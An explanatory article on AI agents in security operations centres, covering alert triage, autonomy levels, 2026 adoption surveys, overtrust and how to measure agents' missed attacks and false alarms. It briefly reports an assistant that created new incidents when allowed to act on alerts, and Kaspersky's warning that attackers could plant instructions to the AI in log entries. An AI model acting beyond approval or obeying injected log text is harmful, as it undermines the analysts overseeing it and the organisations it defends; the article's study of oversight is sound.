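# Autonomous AI in cyber defence: error rates, overtrust and human oversight

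## What security teams do and what they hand over to AI

Autonomous AI in cyber defence is the use of AI systems to do a security team's work (sorting warnings, investigating suspected break-ins, cutting off attackers, repairing flawed software) with little or no human approval. Most of this work is done by a security operations centre, or SOC, the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. SOCs have automated parts of the job for years, but language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can now also decide whether a warning matters and what to do about it, which used to require human judgement. Whether an organisation should let a model make these decisions alone depends on how often it errs, whether it tends to miss attacks or raise false alarms, and whether anybody would notice the errors.

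According to *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a guide from the American non-profit research company MITRE, there are thousands of security operations centres (SOCs), and no two are organised exactly alike. A small business may have none, or buy the service from an outside provider. The division of labour described below is therefore idealised.

### One alert, handled by people

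Suppose an accountant works in Manchester, and at three in the morning somebody logs in to her account from Brazil with the right password. Nobody at her firm has ever logged in from there.

At this point the login is only an event. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, such as a login attempt. An incident is an occurrence that actually or imminently endangers information or systems without lawful authority, or that breaks or threatens to break the law or security policy. Much of a SOC's work is determining which events are incidents.

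Software does the detection. Microsoft's *How to investigate anomaly detection alerts* covers this case under the name "activity from infrequent country". Elsewhere, Microsoft says the detection engine stores the places a user has logged in from and raises an alert (a notice that some activity may be an attack) when a login comes from somewhere new or long unvisited. Microsoft's two descriptions differ on whether the engine compares the login with the user's own past logins or with those of everybody in the organisation. Under the second rule, a thief logging in from a country where the firm has a branch office would not set off this alert. Either way, the alert is weak evidence, and Microsoft lists it among "low-fidelity" detections that may not deserve an alert of their own.

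The next step is triage, the first decision on an alert, when an analyst either closes it as harmless or escalates it for further investigation. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) assigns this job to the most junior analysts, known as Tier 1. The analyst compares the device, browser and network address with the ones the accountant normally uses, and checks for harmless explanations. The accountant may be on holiday, or using a VPN, a service that makes a connection appear to come from another place. If she turns out to be a frequent traveller, Microsoft advises the analyst to dismiss the alert and exclude her from the rule in future. That saves work, but the rule will then not raise an alert if a thief later steals her password.

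If the analyst escalates, a Tier 2 colleague reviews everything the account has done since the login, looking for large downloads or a new rule that forwards the accountant's mail to an outside address. Attackers sometimes give such a rule an inconspicuous name, such as a single full stop. The analyst may also phone the accountant or her manager to ask about the login.

She is at home in bed, so the login was not hers. Tier 2 now moves to containment, which means stopping a suspected attack. The analyst suspends the account, resets the password and judges when it is safe to switch the account back on. If the thief has also reached her laptop, the analyst can cut it off from the network. Tier 3, the senior specialists, then search for other footholds and adjust the detection rules. Mohsin and colleagues add a fourth tier for policy and major decisions in a crisis such as a ransomware outbreak.

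### The tools that came before language models

The record of the login sits in one system, the laptop's activity in another and the network traffic in a third. A SIEM (security information and event management platform) collects these records, or logs, in one searchable store, compares them with a baseline of normal activity, and produces alerts. Analysts search the store using a query language. Nearly every later step in the accountant's case draws on it, so records missing from the store are also missing from the investigation. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), guidance for practitioners from several government agencies, gives the example of an organisation that collects logs from 10 of its 12 Active Directory servers, the machines that manage accounts and permissions, and so has a blind spot on the other two. The agencies also point out that a failed query often returns no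 report, which people can mistake for having nothing to report.

A second type of tool, endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, runs on individual laptops and servers. It records what programs do, flags abnormal behaviour and can isolate the machine. MITRE considers endpoint data generally more informative than network traffic for detecting and confirming intrusions.

A playbook is a fixed sequence of automated steps for a given type of event. Playbooks run on a platform called SOAR, short for security orchestration, automation and response. In the accountant's case, a playbook might message her and her manager if the login comes from a new country and the address is not one of the firm's VPNs, then suspend the account if she denies the login. Microsoft suggests the messaging step. An engineer has written every branch in advance, so anybody can read the playbook and know what it will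 do.

SOAR playbooks can act without human approval, and they can make mistakes. The multi-agency guidance *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* warns that a badly configured platform may mistake ordinary behaviour for an attack and isolate the user or system, disrupting services. It considers SOAR usually unsuitable for organisations without an experienced security team or an established SIEM. It would be odd to hold an AI agent to a lower standard, since it reads the same logs and can trigger the same actions.

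SOCs have also long used AI, in the form of machine-learning models that score how unusual an event is. Microsoft's impossible-travel detection, which is similar to the one in the example, uses such a model to ignore obviously harmless cases. These models rank or filter events, and a person or a playbook carries out the remaining steps.

Security teams are under pressure to hand over more work to AI because they receive so many alerts. Mohsin and colleagues cite a global study in which SOC teams faced 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them. Their article gives three different figures for the share of alerts that are false, all taken from other people's work: "up to 99%", "as much as 80%" and 90%. These figures are weak evidence for the exact share, but there is little dispute that false alerts are common. The strongest argument for letting software try to assess alerts is that people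 never look at many of them.

### What an AI agent changes

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out steps using tools, such as log searches or account changes. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes a continuous loop of planning, acting and reflecting on the result, and contrasts it with classical monitoring, which checks predefined data streams against fixed rules. An agent that finds something odd can widen the search to other users or machines and fetch more logs.

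Google's Triage and Investigation Agent is one such product. Going by Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent*, it would handle the accountant's login roughly as follows. After the alert appears, the agent waits five minutes by default so that late log entries can arrive. It then reads the alert and makes a first assessment of risk. If it rates the login as low risk, it stops without searching further. Otherwise, it looks up the Brazilian address in Google's threat intelligence, checks when that address first appeared in the firm's records, and searches the logs for related activity.

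From here on, the agent follows no script but looks at what it has found, identifies gaps and makes a new plan. If it finds a strange forwarding rule in the accountant's mailbox, it might search for the same rule in her colleagues' mailboxes. If the mailbox is clean, it might check her file downloads instead. It finishes with a verdict (true positive or false positive), a level of confidence and a written explanation. Google Cloud says investigations take 60 seconds on average and 20 minutes at most. An analyst can read the steps afterwards, but nobody can list them in advance the way they can with a playbook.

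The agent's verdict is in effect a decision on whether to escalate the alert. In *Be one step ahead with the Google SecOps Alert Triage and Investigation*, which announces the preview version, Google staff member WendyWillner (2025) explains that "true positive" means the evidence warrants further human review, and "false positive" means there is no substantial evidence to support the alert. A "false positive" verdict is therefore a weaker claim than "the login was harmless". If the accountant's laptop never sent its logs to the SIEM, a search for suspicious activity on it will find nothing, and the agent may treat that as a reason to close the alert. Google checks the agent partly by comparing its verdicts with those of human experts on the same alerts. This is a sensible test of agreement, but it would count an attack that both missed as a success.

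Google Cloud's *Agentic Automation* shows how customers can attach actions to the agent's verdict by placing the agent inside a playbook. In the worked example, the playbook responds to a true positive with steps such as blocking the user or isolating the machine. It closes the alert automatically if the verdict is a false positive with high confidence, and sends it to an analyst if confidence is low or medium. TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds* describes the fixed playbooks as the part that keeps high-impact actions under analyst control. Playbooks can do this if the customer builds in an approval step, but Google Cloud's example has none between the verdict and isolating the machine. TechInformed also notes that Google's post lacked false-positive rates and detailed criteria for when containment needs human approval.

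### Five levels of autonomy

How far a system may go before a person must be involved is its autonomy level. Mohsin and colleagues set out five, on the model of the car industry's scale for self-driving vehicles. Applied to one action, suspending the accountant's account, they look like this:

| Level | Who does what | Suspending an account |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A person does the work | An analyst reads the logs and suspends the account |
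| 1 | AI drafts, a person acts | AI recommends suspension; an analyst carries it out |
| 2 | AI acts after approval | AI prepares the suspension and waits for a yes |
| 3 | AI acts within set limits | AI suspends ordinary accounts and refers administrators' accounts to an analyst |
| 4 | AI acts, a person audits | AI suspends any account; somebody reviews its decisions later |

Levels apply to kinds of action rather than to whole products. In Google Cloud's worked example, the same agent searches logs freely and closes some alerts by itself, but must leave others to an analyst. A firm could sensibly let an agent read logs at level 4 and suspend ordinary accounts at level 3, while keeping it at level 2 for isolating the payroll server and at level 0 for deleting anything. These actions differ in how much harm a mistake does and how easily somebody can undo it. For example, a firm can restore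 a wrongly suspended account in minutes but may not be able to recover a deleted mailbox.

The same level number can also mean different things on different scales, so a buyer who hears "level 3" from a vendor needs to know which scale the vendor is using. Lazer and colleagues, too, have five levels, from 0 to 4, but theirs grade what the AI system is capable of. Their level 2 is a system that uses tools with preset logic, and the definition doesn't mention human approval.

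Mohsin and colleagues go further and offer a formula for the right amount of autonomy:

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

A is autonomy, C is the complexity of the task, R is its risk and T is the analysts' trust in the system, each between 0 and 1; the two λs are weights. Autonomy falls as complexity and risk rise, and increases with trust. If T is 1, the second bracket becomes zero and A equals 1 whatever the risk. Under this formula, a team that trusted its agent completely would let it wipe a server without human approval. Trust here combines how well the system explains itself, its past performance and its uncertainty, and only part of it is based on how often the system has been right.

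Two of the levels are easy to confuse. Approval before action, often called "human in the loop", means that a person must agree to each step first. Supervision, or "human on the loop", means that the system acts while a person watches and can intervene. The labels are not used consistently. Mohsin and colleagues put "human-in-the-loop" in the title of their level 3 but describe analysts at that level as on the loop. A clearer way to distinguish the two is by what happens when the person does nothing. If the analyst is away from the desk at three in the morning, an agent that needs approval leaves the thief in the accountant's mailbox until somebody answers. An agent under supervision suspends the account at once, and if it has misread the situation, the suspension stands until somebody notices. Requiring approval slows the response. Supervision avoids that delay, but when the agent is wrong,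 it works only if the person sees the mistake early enough to reverse it.

### Two ways to be wrong

An agent, a playbook or an analyst can make two opposite mistakes about the accountant's login. A false alarm, or false positive, treats harmless activity as an attack. A missed attack, or false negative, treats a real attack as harmless. (How to turn these into rates is a matter for the next section but one.)

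False alarms can lose business and take up analysts' time, but the people affected complain, so the organisation learns of the mistakes and can count them. Microsoft gives the example of a senior executive on holiday who is locked out of the orders application just as a key client's large last-minute order needs her approval. She will call within minutes. The count depends on how false alarms are defined. Microsoft has a separate class, the "benign true positive", for activity that was rightly flagged as suspicious but turned out to be innocent, such as an authorised test of the defences. A vendor who leaves that class out of its false alarms will report a lower false-alarm figure.

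When an agent wrongly closes an alert about a real attack, the attack continues and the alert looks like the thousands that were closed correctly. The mistake is discovered only if somebody looks for it or the damage surfaces in another way. MITRE recommends threat hunting, a deliberate search for intruders that alerts did not catch, as one of the best ways to find them. Mohsin and colleagues cite an IBM figure that organisations take 204 days on average to identify a breach. A year with no detected breaches is therefore poor evidence that an agent in charge of triage has missed nothing.

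*Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* describes alert fatigue, in which analysts receive so many false alarms that they miss real attacks or respond to them late. Making the system less sensitive, or having an agent close more alerts, would reduce the false alarms analysts see, but either can increase the number of missed attacks. The paper describes missed attacks as a particular danger because security teams may come to depend on the platform's alerts and feel reassured when there are none.

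Overtrust is relying on a system more than its measured reliability warrants. One form of it is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion, or to do nothing because the system raised no alert, despite contrary evidence. The Tier 2 analyst shows automation bias by reading "false positive, high confidence" and closing the accountant's case while the strange forwarding rule is open on the other screen.

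## How far organisations let AI act alone in 2026

When an AI agent closes a case by itself, nobody looks at the evidence, such as an accountant's mailbox, whereas an analyst who trusts the agent's verdict too much at least has that evidence open. It is hard to say how many organisations let agents close cases alone in 2026, partly because a firm can buy and install an agent but still require approval for everything it does.

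Buccigrossi (2026) writes in *RSAC 2026*, his account of the security industry's conference in San Francisco, that many vendors now offer an "AI SOC", with agents that carry out several steps of an investigation through other tools. A year earlier, he says, most had only added summaries or a chat window to existing products.

### How many SOCs have installed AI

In a November 2026 survey by Strike48, a startup that sells AI agents to security teams, 74% of respondents said they had deployed agents in their SOC, up from 36% in May, and 49% used them for more than one purpose. The 74% is the highest recent figure for agents, as opposed to AI of any kind. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the survey covered 534 security and IT leaders in the UK, Canada and the US, all at organisations with at least 200 employees.

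That would be a doubling in six months. However, Strike48's earlier report, *2026 State of Agentic Security*, polled only 100 people, all of them chief information security officers (CISOs), their deputies or security directors. If the 36% comes from that poll, its margin of error is about nine points either way. Chance alone can't explain the rise, but some of it may come from asking different kinds of people.

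The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, has less to gain from reporting high AI use, although it sells courses on AI and takes sponsorship from vendors. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports that 79% of 444 practitioners use AI or machine learning. Only 36% have made it a defined part of their SOC's work, and the other 43% use it outside any defined workflow. "AI or machine learning" also includes older models that score how unusual a login is, so the 79% does not measure how many practitioners use agents.

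A second SANS survey, *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), covers security work more broadly and found that 78% of 536 practitioners use AI in their security strategy, up from 50% in 2025. Everybody in the sample worked for an organisation that was already implementing AI or planning to, which pushes the figure up. Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT are the most common tools, and 39% of respondents describe their use of generative AI for security tasks as informal, with no policy. An analyst who asks ChatGPT to explain a log could count as a user. Bromiley works for Prophet Security, which sells AI for SOCs, and the SANS Institute (2026) lists 14 sponsors, including Google and Microsoft.

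The surveys agree much more closely on established use. Of Bromiley's AI users, 45% chose one of the three most advanced descriptions of their deployment (mature production, mission-critical or fully autonomous). That is about 35% of the whole sample, close to Crowley's 36%. Two vendors of AI for SOCs got similar results. Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports that 40% of 250 respondents run AI in their SOC and another 56% are evaluating or piloting it. Dropzone AI found 39% in full production (Kelly, 2026, *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*). The questions differ, so the agreement is partly luck, but a reasonable estimate is that AI is an established part of the work in somewhat more than a third of SOCs. Strike48's 74% probably includes lighter use.

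The *SOC-CMM 2026 Maturity Report*, a benchmark of roughly 200 SOCs, found that 71% of respondents had got some value or none from AI, while 19% reported good value and about 10% excellent value (cited in The Hacker News, 2026). Building tools in-house seems especially risky, since Kohgadai reports that 46% of the teams that did so have scrapped or replaced them.

### How many let it act without approval

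Three of these surveys, or similar ones, covered how far organisations let AI act alone. Darktrace, which sells AI that detects and responds to attacks, published its figures in *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026*.

| Survey | Base | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike48, in Infosecurity Magazine | Security and IT leaders | Agents act with high or full autonomy | 30% |
| Strike48, in Infosecurity Magazine | Security and IT leaders | Agents act within defined boundaries | 23% |
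| Darktrace | Security professionals | AI can act independently, including some remediation | 14% |
| Bromiley | Practitioners whose organisations use AI | AI operates with very little oversight | 7% |

In Strike48's survey, the remaining 47% have people carry out the actions or approve them beforehand. The three answers add up to 100%, so the percentages probably exclude the 26% of organisations without agents. If so, about 22% of the whole sample allow high or full autonomy.

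But agents that act within set limits (level 3 on the scale in the previous section) also act without asking each time. If we include them, 53% of organisations with agents let an agent do something alone, or about 39% of the sample. That is far above Darktrace's 14%, even though Darktrace's wording also covers AI that takes only some actions independently.

The results most likely differ because the surveys covered different actions. Darktrace asked about remediation, which means stopping an attack or repairing its effects, and 70% chose "action with human approval". Strike48's categories, as Infosecurity Magazine reports them, don't separate closing an alert from disabling an account. A firm whose agent closes alerts on its own but needs approval to disable an account could truthfully choose "high autonomy" in Strike48's survey and "action with human approval" in Darktrace's.

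Answers also vary by role. Among Darktrace's respondents, 18% of CISOs said AI could act independently, compared with 9% of threat analysts, who are closer to the work. Darktrace suspects that executives overrate their own defences. It may be right, but leaders don't always report more advanced use of AI. In Bromiley's survey, 11% of practitioners using AI called it mission-critical, compared with one of the 57 senior leaders in a separate group.

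For actions that can disrupt a business, Darktrace's figure deserves more weight than Strike48's, because its question is more specific and a low number doesn't help Darktrace sell autonomous response. It is still a vendor's survey, and all of these respondents are describing their own organisations. The surveys suggest that about one SOC in ten lets AI take disruptive steps alone, and that a considerably larger minority lets it close alerts. Only 25% of Bromiley's respondents track the share of real threats that their AI catches, so few could say how well this is going.

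### Gathering evidence is routine

Organisations use AI most for read-only tasks. In Bromiley's survey, 56% use generative AI to analyse logs, 51% to explain threats and 40% to write incident reports. Incident investigation is now the most common use of AI overall, at 47%, whereas a year earlier the most common use was spotting anomalies. In Dropzone's survey, 39% use AI for "autonomous investigations", but an agent can investigate alone and still leave the verdict to a person.

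The best-known trial of such tools in working SOCs supports this division of labour. Ankit Gupta of the car-loan company Exeter Finance and Shilpi Mittal of the meat producer Tyson Foods presented it at RSAC 2026. The trial lasted six months, according to OODA Loop (2026), though that article swaps the two speakers' employers.

*How banks can safely use AI in the cyber operations center* (American Banker, 2026) describes an assistant that two engineers built. It summarised alerts, collected evidence from the five to seven tools an analyst would otherwise open, linked each claim to its source and suggested further searches. It could read but not act, and an analyst had to approve every response. The engineers reported that the average time to detect a threat fell by 36%, the average time to respond by 22%, and false positives by 16 points. When they asked the model to make decisions or act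 on alerts, it created new incidents.

This was a conference talk about the speakers' own tools at two companies, so it is weaker evidence than the word "study" suggests. American Banker's account doesn't give the number of alerts, mention a comparison group or count the incidents that the AI caused. The improvement in detection time is also puzzling, because an assistant that summarises alerts starts work only after there is an alert. The talk does show that two teams that were free to automate the response tried it and chose to keep human approval.

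### Closing alerts is on trial, except at some service providers

Many teams want AI to take over first-line triage, but fewer are ready to let it. In Strike48's earlier poll, 84% agreed that agents should do the work of Tier 1 analysts, but only 22% were ready to automate even basic Tier 1 tasks. When Bromiley asked practitioners where they were confident in AI decisions made without human involvement, 37% chose alert triage and 30% chose confirming that a threat is real. He interprets these answers as willingness to let AI act without review, but a team can be confident in a system it has never allowed to act.

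Some managed services have gone much further. Sophos, which defends more than 60,000 customers, told PCQuest that autonomous functions review, resolve and close more than 50% of the cases in its managed service. Several systems assess each case, and uncertain ones can go to a senior analyst. Sophos did not say how often cases were closed wrongly, and "autonomous functions" may include fixed rules as well as language models.

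Surveys of what organisations have deployed can miss AI that acts alone at an outside provider. Crowley notes that SOCs often outsource monitoring, either for nights and weekends or as a first line of triage. A company that has never installed an agent may therefore already have AI closing alerts about its systems. Its managers would learn this from the provider's contract or by asking, and they would probably say in a survey that they had not deployed any.

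### AI-led containment is uncommon

Organisations have long used playbooks to contain attacks automatically. Far fewer let an AI model decide whether containment is warranted and then carry it out. The best available figure for this is Darktrace's 14%. In Bromiley's survey, 39% of respondents use AI for "automated incident response", but that could include drafting a report or starting a playbook after an analyst agrees.

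When providers act early, they tend to choose steps they can reverse. Aaron Bugal, Sophos's regional security chief, told PCQuest that a service might stop a suspicious process from spreading, or block a user from opening new sessions, while the investigation continues. In the accountant's case, blocking new sessions would keep the thief from logging in again while an analyst tried to reach her. Bugal wants a person to be able to stop or redirect any action that could affect essential systems.

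Kaspersky's *Is it possible to build a fully autonomous SOC?* describes another compromise, in which the AI investigates but ordinary code with fixed rules decides whether to isolate a machine. Kaspersky, a security vendor, says very few organisations have seen a meaningful return from autonomous decisions and response, though practitioners report success with adding context to alerts and filtering out noise.

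### AI often finds software flaws but seldom repairs them alone

AI is now common in application security, the work of finding and fixing weaknesses in software. In Bromiley's survey, 67% of respondents use it, up from 37% in 2025. It mostly supports testing, with 51% adding it to tools that probe a running program and 43% to tools that scan source code. 40% are confident in AI's ranking of which flaws to fix first when no one has reviewed it.

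Ranking a flaw or writing a fix changes nothing on a live system until someone installs the fix. Bromiley gives no figure for teams that let AI install fixes without review. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the security analyst Anton Chuvakin considers both autonomous patching of legacy systems and autonomous response to intrusions plausible but risky. A bad patch to an old payroll system may stop the payroll, and few people may remember how the system works. For now, unattended repair of live systems is among the rare uses of AI.

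### Will there ever be a fully autonomous SOC?

Gartner, a research and advisory firm, predicts that no security operations centre (SOC) will ever be autonomous, in a report titled "Predict 2025: There Will Never Be an Autonomous SOC". In the abstract, as a reseller reproduces it, Gartner argues that people will always contribute critical skills and that security leaders should use AI to support staff rather than replace them completely. The summary of Gartner's *SOC automation challenges and the reality of AI integration* (2025) gives two reasons against full automation: the need for human oversight and the appearance of new threats. It recommends automating individual tasks instead of the whole process. Shoard (2026), also writing for Gartner, adds the risks of lost skills, over-reliance and misspent budgets in *安全运营中心如何以安全的方式加快实现AI增强* (roughly, how SOCs can safely speed up their use of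 AI).

The prediction of "never" is narrow, because a SOC that closed 95% of its alerts automatically and employed three engineers would not refute it. The prediction also has no date on which anybody could check it. Gartner does expect great changes in who does the work. Gartner's *The Roles Required for the AI-Enabled SOC* forecasts that security operations teams will have 50% more engineers than analysts by 2028, as AI absorbs the Tier 1 analyst's job.

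Forrester, a competitor of Gartner's, reached the same conclusion by a different argument in *The “Autonomous SOC” Is A Pipe Dream*. It argues that chess suits a machine because both players accept fixed rules, whereas attackers break rules, including the ones built into defensive software. Forrester concludes that technology lacks the ingenuity the job needs. This argument holds well for playbooks but less well for agents, which can change their plan as they go. Attackers also seem to find AI useful for breaking rules, since 44% of Bromiley's respondents report seeing AI-assisted exploitation of software flaws.

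The Nation Thailand's *Can security operations ever be fully autonomous?* makes a third argument, that complete automation would need flawless accuracy, which nobody can achieve. That standard would also rule out human teams, which are not flawless either. It makes more sense to compare the AI's mistakes with those of the people it would replace, including the alerts they never open.

Advocates of autonomy emphasise those unopened alerts. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, says enterprises face more than 3,000 alerts a day and many leave nearly half uninvestigated, and Dropzone's survey puts the uninvestigated share at 55%. But the typical load may be much lighter. Kohgadai, whose employer also profits from the problem, reports a median of about 100 alerts a day. A small team with 100 alerts might manage with better filtering and an assistant that collects evidence,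 while a firm with thousands has a stronger reason to let an agent close some of them.

In Help Net Security's *I underestimated how fast security teams would trust AI to act*, a writer from Exaforce, which sells an AI platform for SOCs, says security teams have been quicker to adopt such AI than he expected. He attributes this to faster attacks and to better data, which lets analysts check the AI's reasoning. He says teams start with recommendations that a person approves, then give the AI more freedom as it builds a record of being right.

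His main example involves little action by the AI, though. Exaforce's customer Invisible Technologies cut its average investigation time by 95%, but the platform there triages alerts and presents evidence for analysts to check. In the one case he describes, it traced suspicious activity to a shared employee workspace, and the team could confirm that the activity was harmless. This is good evidence that the platform speeds up investigations, but it does very little to support letting AI disable accounts.

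Strike48's co-founder, Tim Leehealy, told Infosecurity Magazine that the models are mature enough but most teams use them badly, by giving one agent a long prompt and many tools. He recommends narrow tasks and fixed steps. The advice is sensible, and Kaspersky also recommends narrow tasks, but Strike48 sells agents and so has an interest in blaming poor results on how customers set them up.

Other vendors sell AI together with people to direct it. Sophos argues that AI doesn't know a customer's business, so shutting down a compromised server may be technically correct but ruinous at the wrong moment. Sophos profits from this argument because its managed service includes human analysts, but the problem is real. Kaspersky makes a similar point about the undocumented knowledge that SOCs rely on, and warns that an attacker could plant instructions to the AI in a log entry. Without human approval,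 one error could spread across thousands of machines at once. Kaspersky also concedes that waiting for approval gives up the speed that made the agent attractive.

Gaps in an agent's knowledge of the business are a reason for caution today, but they don't prove that autonomy is impossible. A firm can write down which servers must never go offline on a Friday and have software enforce the rule. The firm can't list every such fact in advance, so the case for human approval is strongest where a missing fact would cause serious harm.

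All of these vendors still see a role for people in the SOC. Exaforce's writer wants people in charge of the most consequential decisions, and Sophos combines automatic closure with human analysts. The vendors disagree over how many decisions can go through without a person, and how soon. Strike48's own survey suggests that agents have not emptied the SOC so far, since 42% of respondents are retraining Tier 1 analysts to supervise agents and 30% are hiring more entry-level analysts. Those supervisors may not be able to keep up. Dennis Xu of Gartner told Cybersecurity Dive that employees will probably never keep up with how fast companies build agents, and that other agents will eventually have to monitor those agents.

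## How to measure a system's errors before relying on it

An analyst or agent supervising an AI agent needs to know how often that agent is wrong, and whether it tends to miss attacks or raise false alarms. Few teams track this, but a team can measure it before letting the agent close alerts or block anything. A single percentage is not enough to describe the result, because it combines both kinds of error.

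### Four counts and the rates they give

Besides the two mistakes, a missed attack (false negative, FN) and a false alarm (false positive, FP), there are two ways for a triage decision to be right: the agent escalates a real attack (true positive, TP) or closes a harmless alert (true negative, TN). Suppose a SOC gets 10,000 alerts a day, 10 of them from real attacks, and its agent escalates 95% of the attack alerts and 2% of the harmless ones. An average day then looks like this:

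| | Escalated | Closed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a real attack | 9.5 (TP) | 0.5 (FN) | 10 |
| Harmless | 199.8 (FP) | 9,790.2 (TN) | 9,990 |
| Total | 209.3 | 9,790.7 | 10,000 |

The usual error rates are all ratios of these counts:

| Rate | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall: share of attack alerts that the agent escalates | TP / (TP + FN) | 95% |
| False-alarm rate: share of harmless alerts that it escalates | FP / (FP + TN) | 2% |
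| Precision: share of escalated alerts that are real attacks | TP / (TP + FP) | 4.5% |
| Accuracy: share of all decisions that are right | (TP + TN) / all alerts | 98.0% |
| Share of closed alerts that are truly harmless | TN / (TN + FN) | 99.995% |

The agent reduces the number of alerts analysts have to review from 10,000 to about 209, although only 4.5% of those are real. It also closes one alert about a real attack every two days, or about 180 a year.

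Accuracy is a poor guide to how many attacks an agent misses or how many false alarms it raises. An agent that closed every alert unread would miss every attack and still be 99.9% accurate, because 9,990 of the 10,000 alerts are harmless. If the first agent's recall rose from 95% to 99%, it would miss about 146 fewer attack alerts a year, but its accuracy would rise by only 0.004 percentage points. *100 Wrong Verdicts a Day*, from the vendor D3 Security, calculates that 99% accuracy on 10,000 alerts a day means 100 wrong verdicts. If ten of those alerts were attacks, the errors could be 100 false alarms and no missed attacks, or 90 false alarms and all ten attacks missed.

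The share of closed alerts that are harmless has the same weakness, since it is 99.9% even for the agent that closes every alert. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) also report the share of alerts that reach an analyst (2.1% in the example). They warn that a low share doesn't show that an agent works well, because an agent that dismissed every alert would reduce it to zero. Recall and the false-alarm rate are the two figures to ask for first, and they need to be interpreted together.

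### Why precision collapses in a real SOC

Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all alerts that come from real attacks. Here is the same agent, with the same 95% recall and 2% false-alarm rate, at three base rates:

| Base rate | Where it comes from | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | Tsegai and colleagues' test set | 91% |
| 0.1% | The worked example | 4.5% |
| 0.01% | Network alerts at a supercomputing centre | 0.5% |

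Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, analysed 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at the security operations centre (SOC) of an American supercomputing centre, and could tie only 0.01% of them to true attacks. This was one research network, unusually open to outsiders, so other SOCs will differ. But where true attacks are this rare, nearly all of an agent's escalations could be false alarms, even if the same agent was nearly always right when it escalated in a benchmark.

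The base rate also depends on what counts as an attack. Yang and colleagues count only successful compromises. At least another 27% of their alerts came from failed attempts, and counting these would raise the base rate from one in ten thousand to more than a quarter. In Tsegai and colleagues' test set, 220 of the 225 attack alerts come from an intruder scanning a website for hidden pages and weaknesses. Some SOCs routinely dismiss scans and failed attempts, so an agent that closes a scan alert may be right in one test and wrong in another. A team should therefore write down its own definition of an attack before it starts testing.

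A test should count missed attacks as well as missed alerts, because one attack can set off many alerts. In one break-in that Yang and colleagues reconstruct, an intruder got into a database server and used it to attack other machines, which set off about 1,100 alerts. Of these, 1,069 were of a single type. An agent that escalated only that type would have had 97% recall on alerts, all of it from one attack. Missed alerts also don't always mean missed attacks. In a simulation in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026), a language model closed 109 alerts containing traces of attacks, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open. The 180 missed alerts a year in the worked example could therefore mean anything from no missed attacks to 180.

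Some attacks never reach triage. At the supercomputing centre, 4 of the 11 successful attacks in the period could not be detected from the network alerts, so an agent with perfect recall on those alerts would still have missed them.

### Run the agent beside the analysts

The first step is to have the agent judge live alerts while analysts handle them as usual, without letting it close alerts or change anything. Elastic, which sells a SIEM with triage agents, leaves automatic closing off by default. It suggests that customers start by having the agent add notes and tags to each alert, then compare these with what their analysts would do. This is a good way to learn the product, but a team measuring errors should hide the notes until the analyst has decided, or automation bias will inflate the agreement between agent and analyst.

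The agent shouldn't have access to the analysts' answers either. Tsegai and colleagues kept the correct labels outside the system that their agents could search. This is harder in a working SOC, because past verdicts are part of the evidence. Elastic describes agents that look up how analysts closed alerts from the same rule over the previous 30 days. If 48 of 50 were false positives, the agent takes that into account. This probably improves its verdicts on most days. But if the analysts have been mistakenly closing alerts for one kind of attack, the agent is likely to copy them, and comparing its verdicts with theirs won't reveal the mistake.

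The team should also fix all settings before scoring begins, and score the agent on alerts that came later than those used to adjust it. *REFINE* (2026), a framework for agents that improve with experience, separates the two sets by time. Even with fixed settings, errors may exceed the planned limit on new data. Canale set thresholds on some simulated periods to allow ten false positives a day, then applied them to seven other periods. The better pipelines averaged roughly ten a day, but each exceeded the limit in two to four of the seven periods.

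A trial like this measures the false-alarm rate quickly, since a single day in the worked example includes 9,990 harmless alerts. Recall takes much longer to measure. The supercomputing centre had 11 successful attacks in about four years, so a three-month trial there might well have included none.

### Establish the true labels independently

To score the agent, the team needs to know the correct verdict on each alert. The easiest verdicts to get are those analysts have already given, but they are imperfect. In *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert*, Kersten, Beelen and colleagues watched five junior analysts carry out 400 investigations at a commercial SOC. The analysts looked at related alerts in 48% of the investigations and at evidence about the suspected attack itself in 58%, and their methods varied widely. They were interns with about three months' experience,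 so senior staff may well be more thorough, but junior analysts usually do the triage.

Analysts may also get worse at spotting attacks when they rarely see them. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes an earlier experiment by Dutt and colleagues, who trained two groups to judge simulated alerts. Real attacks made up 52% of the alerts in one group's training and 12% in the other's, which is still a far higher share than in a SOC. Both groups then judged a set in which 32% of the alerts were real, and the group that had seen fewer attacks in training caught fewer and raised more false alarms.

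A past verdict can also reflect a firm's policy rather than whether the alert was a real attack. *REFINE* takes its labels from analysts' decisions to escalate or dismiss, and accepts that two analysts may legitimately label the same alert differently. Such labels show whether an agent follows the firm's habits, which is useful, but not whether it catches attacks. The same problem may affect *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (2025), which reports a false-negative rate of 1.36% over six months in a real SOC. The system learns from analysts' triage actions. If their verdicts were also used to measure its errors, the 1.36% would not include attacks that both the system and the analysts dismissed.

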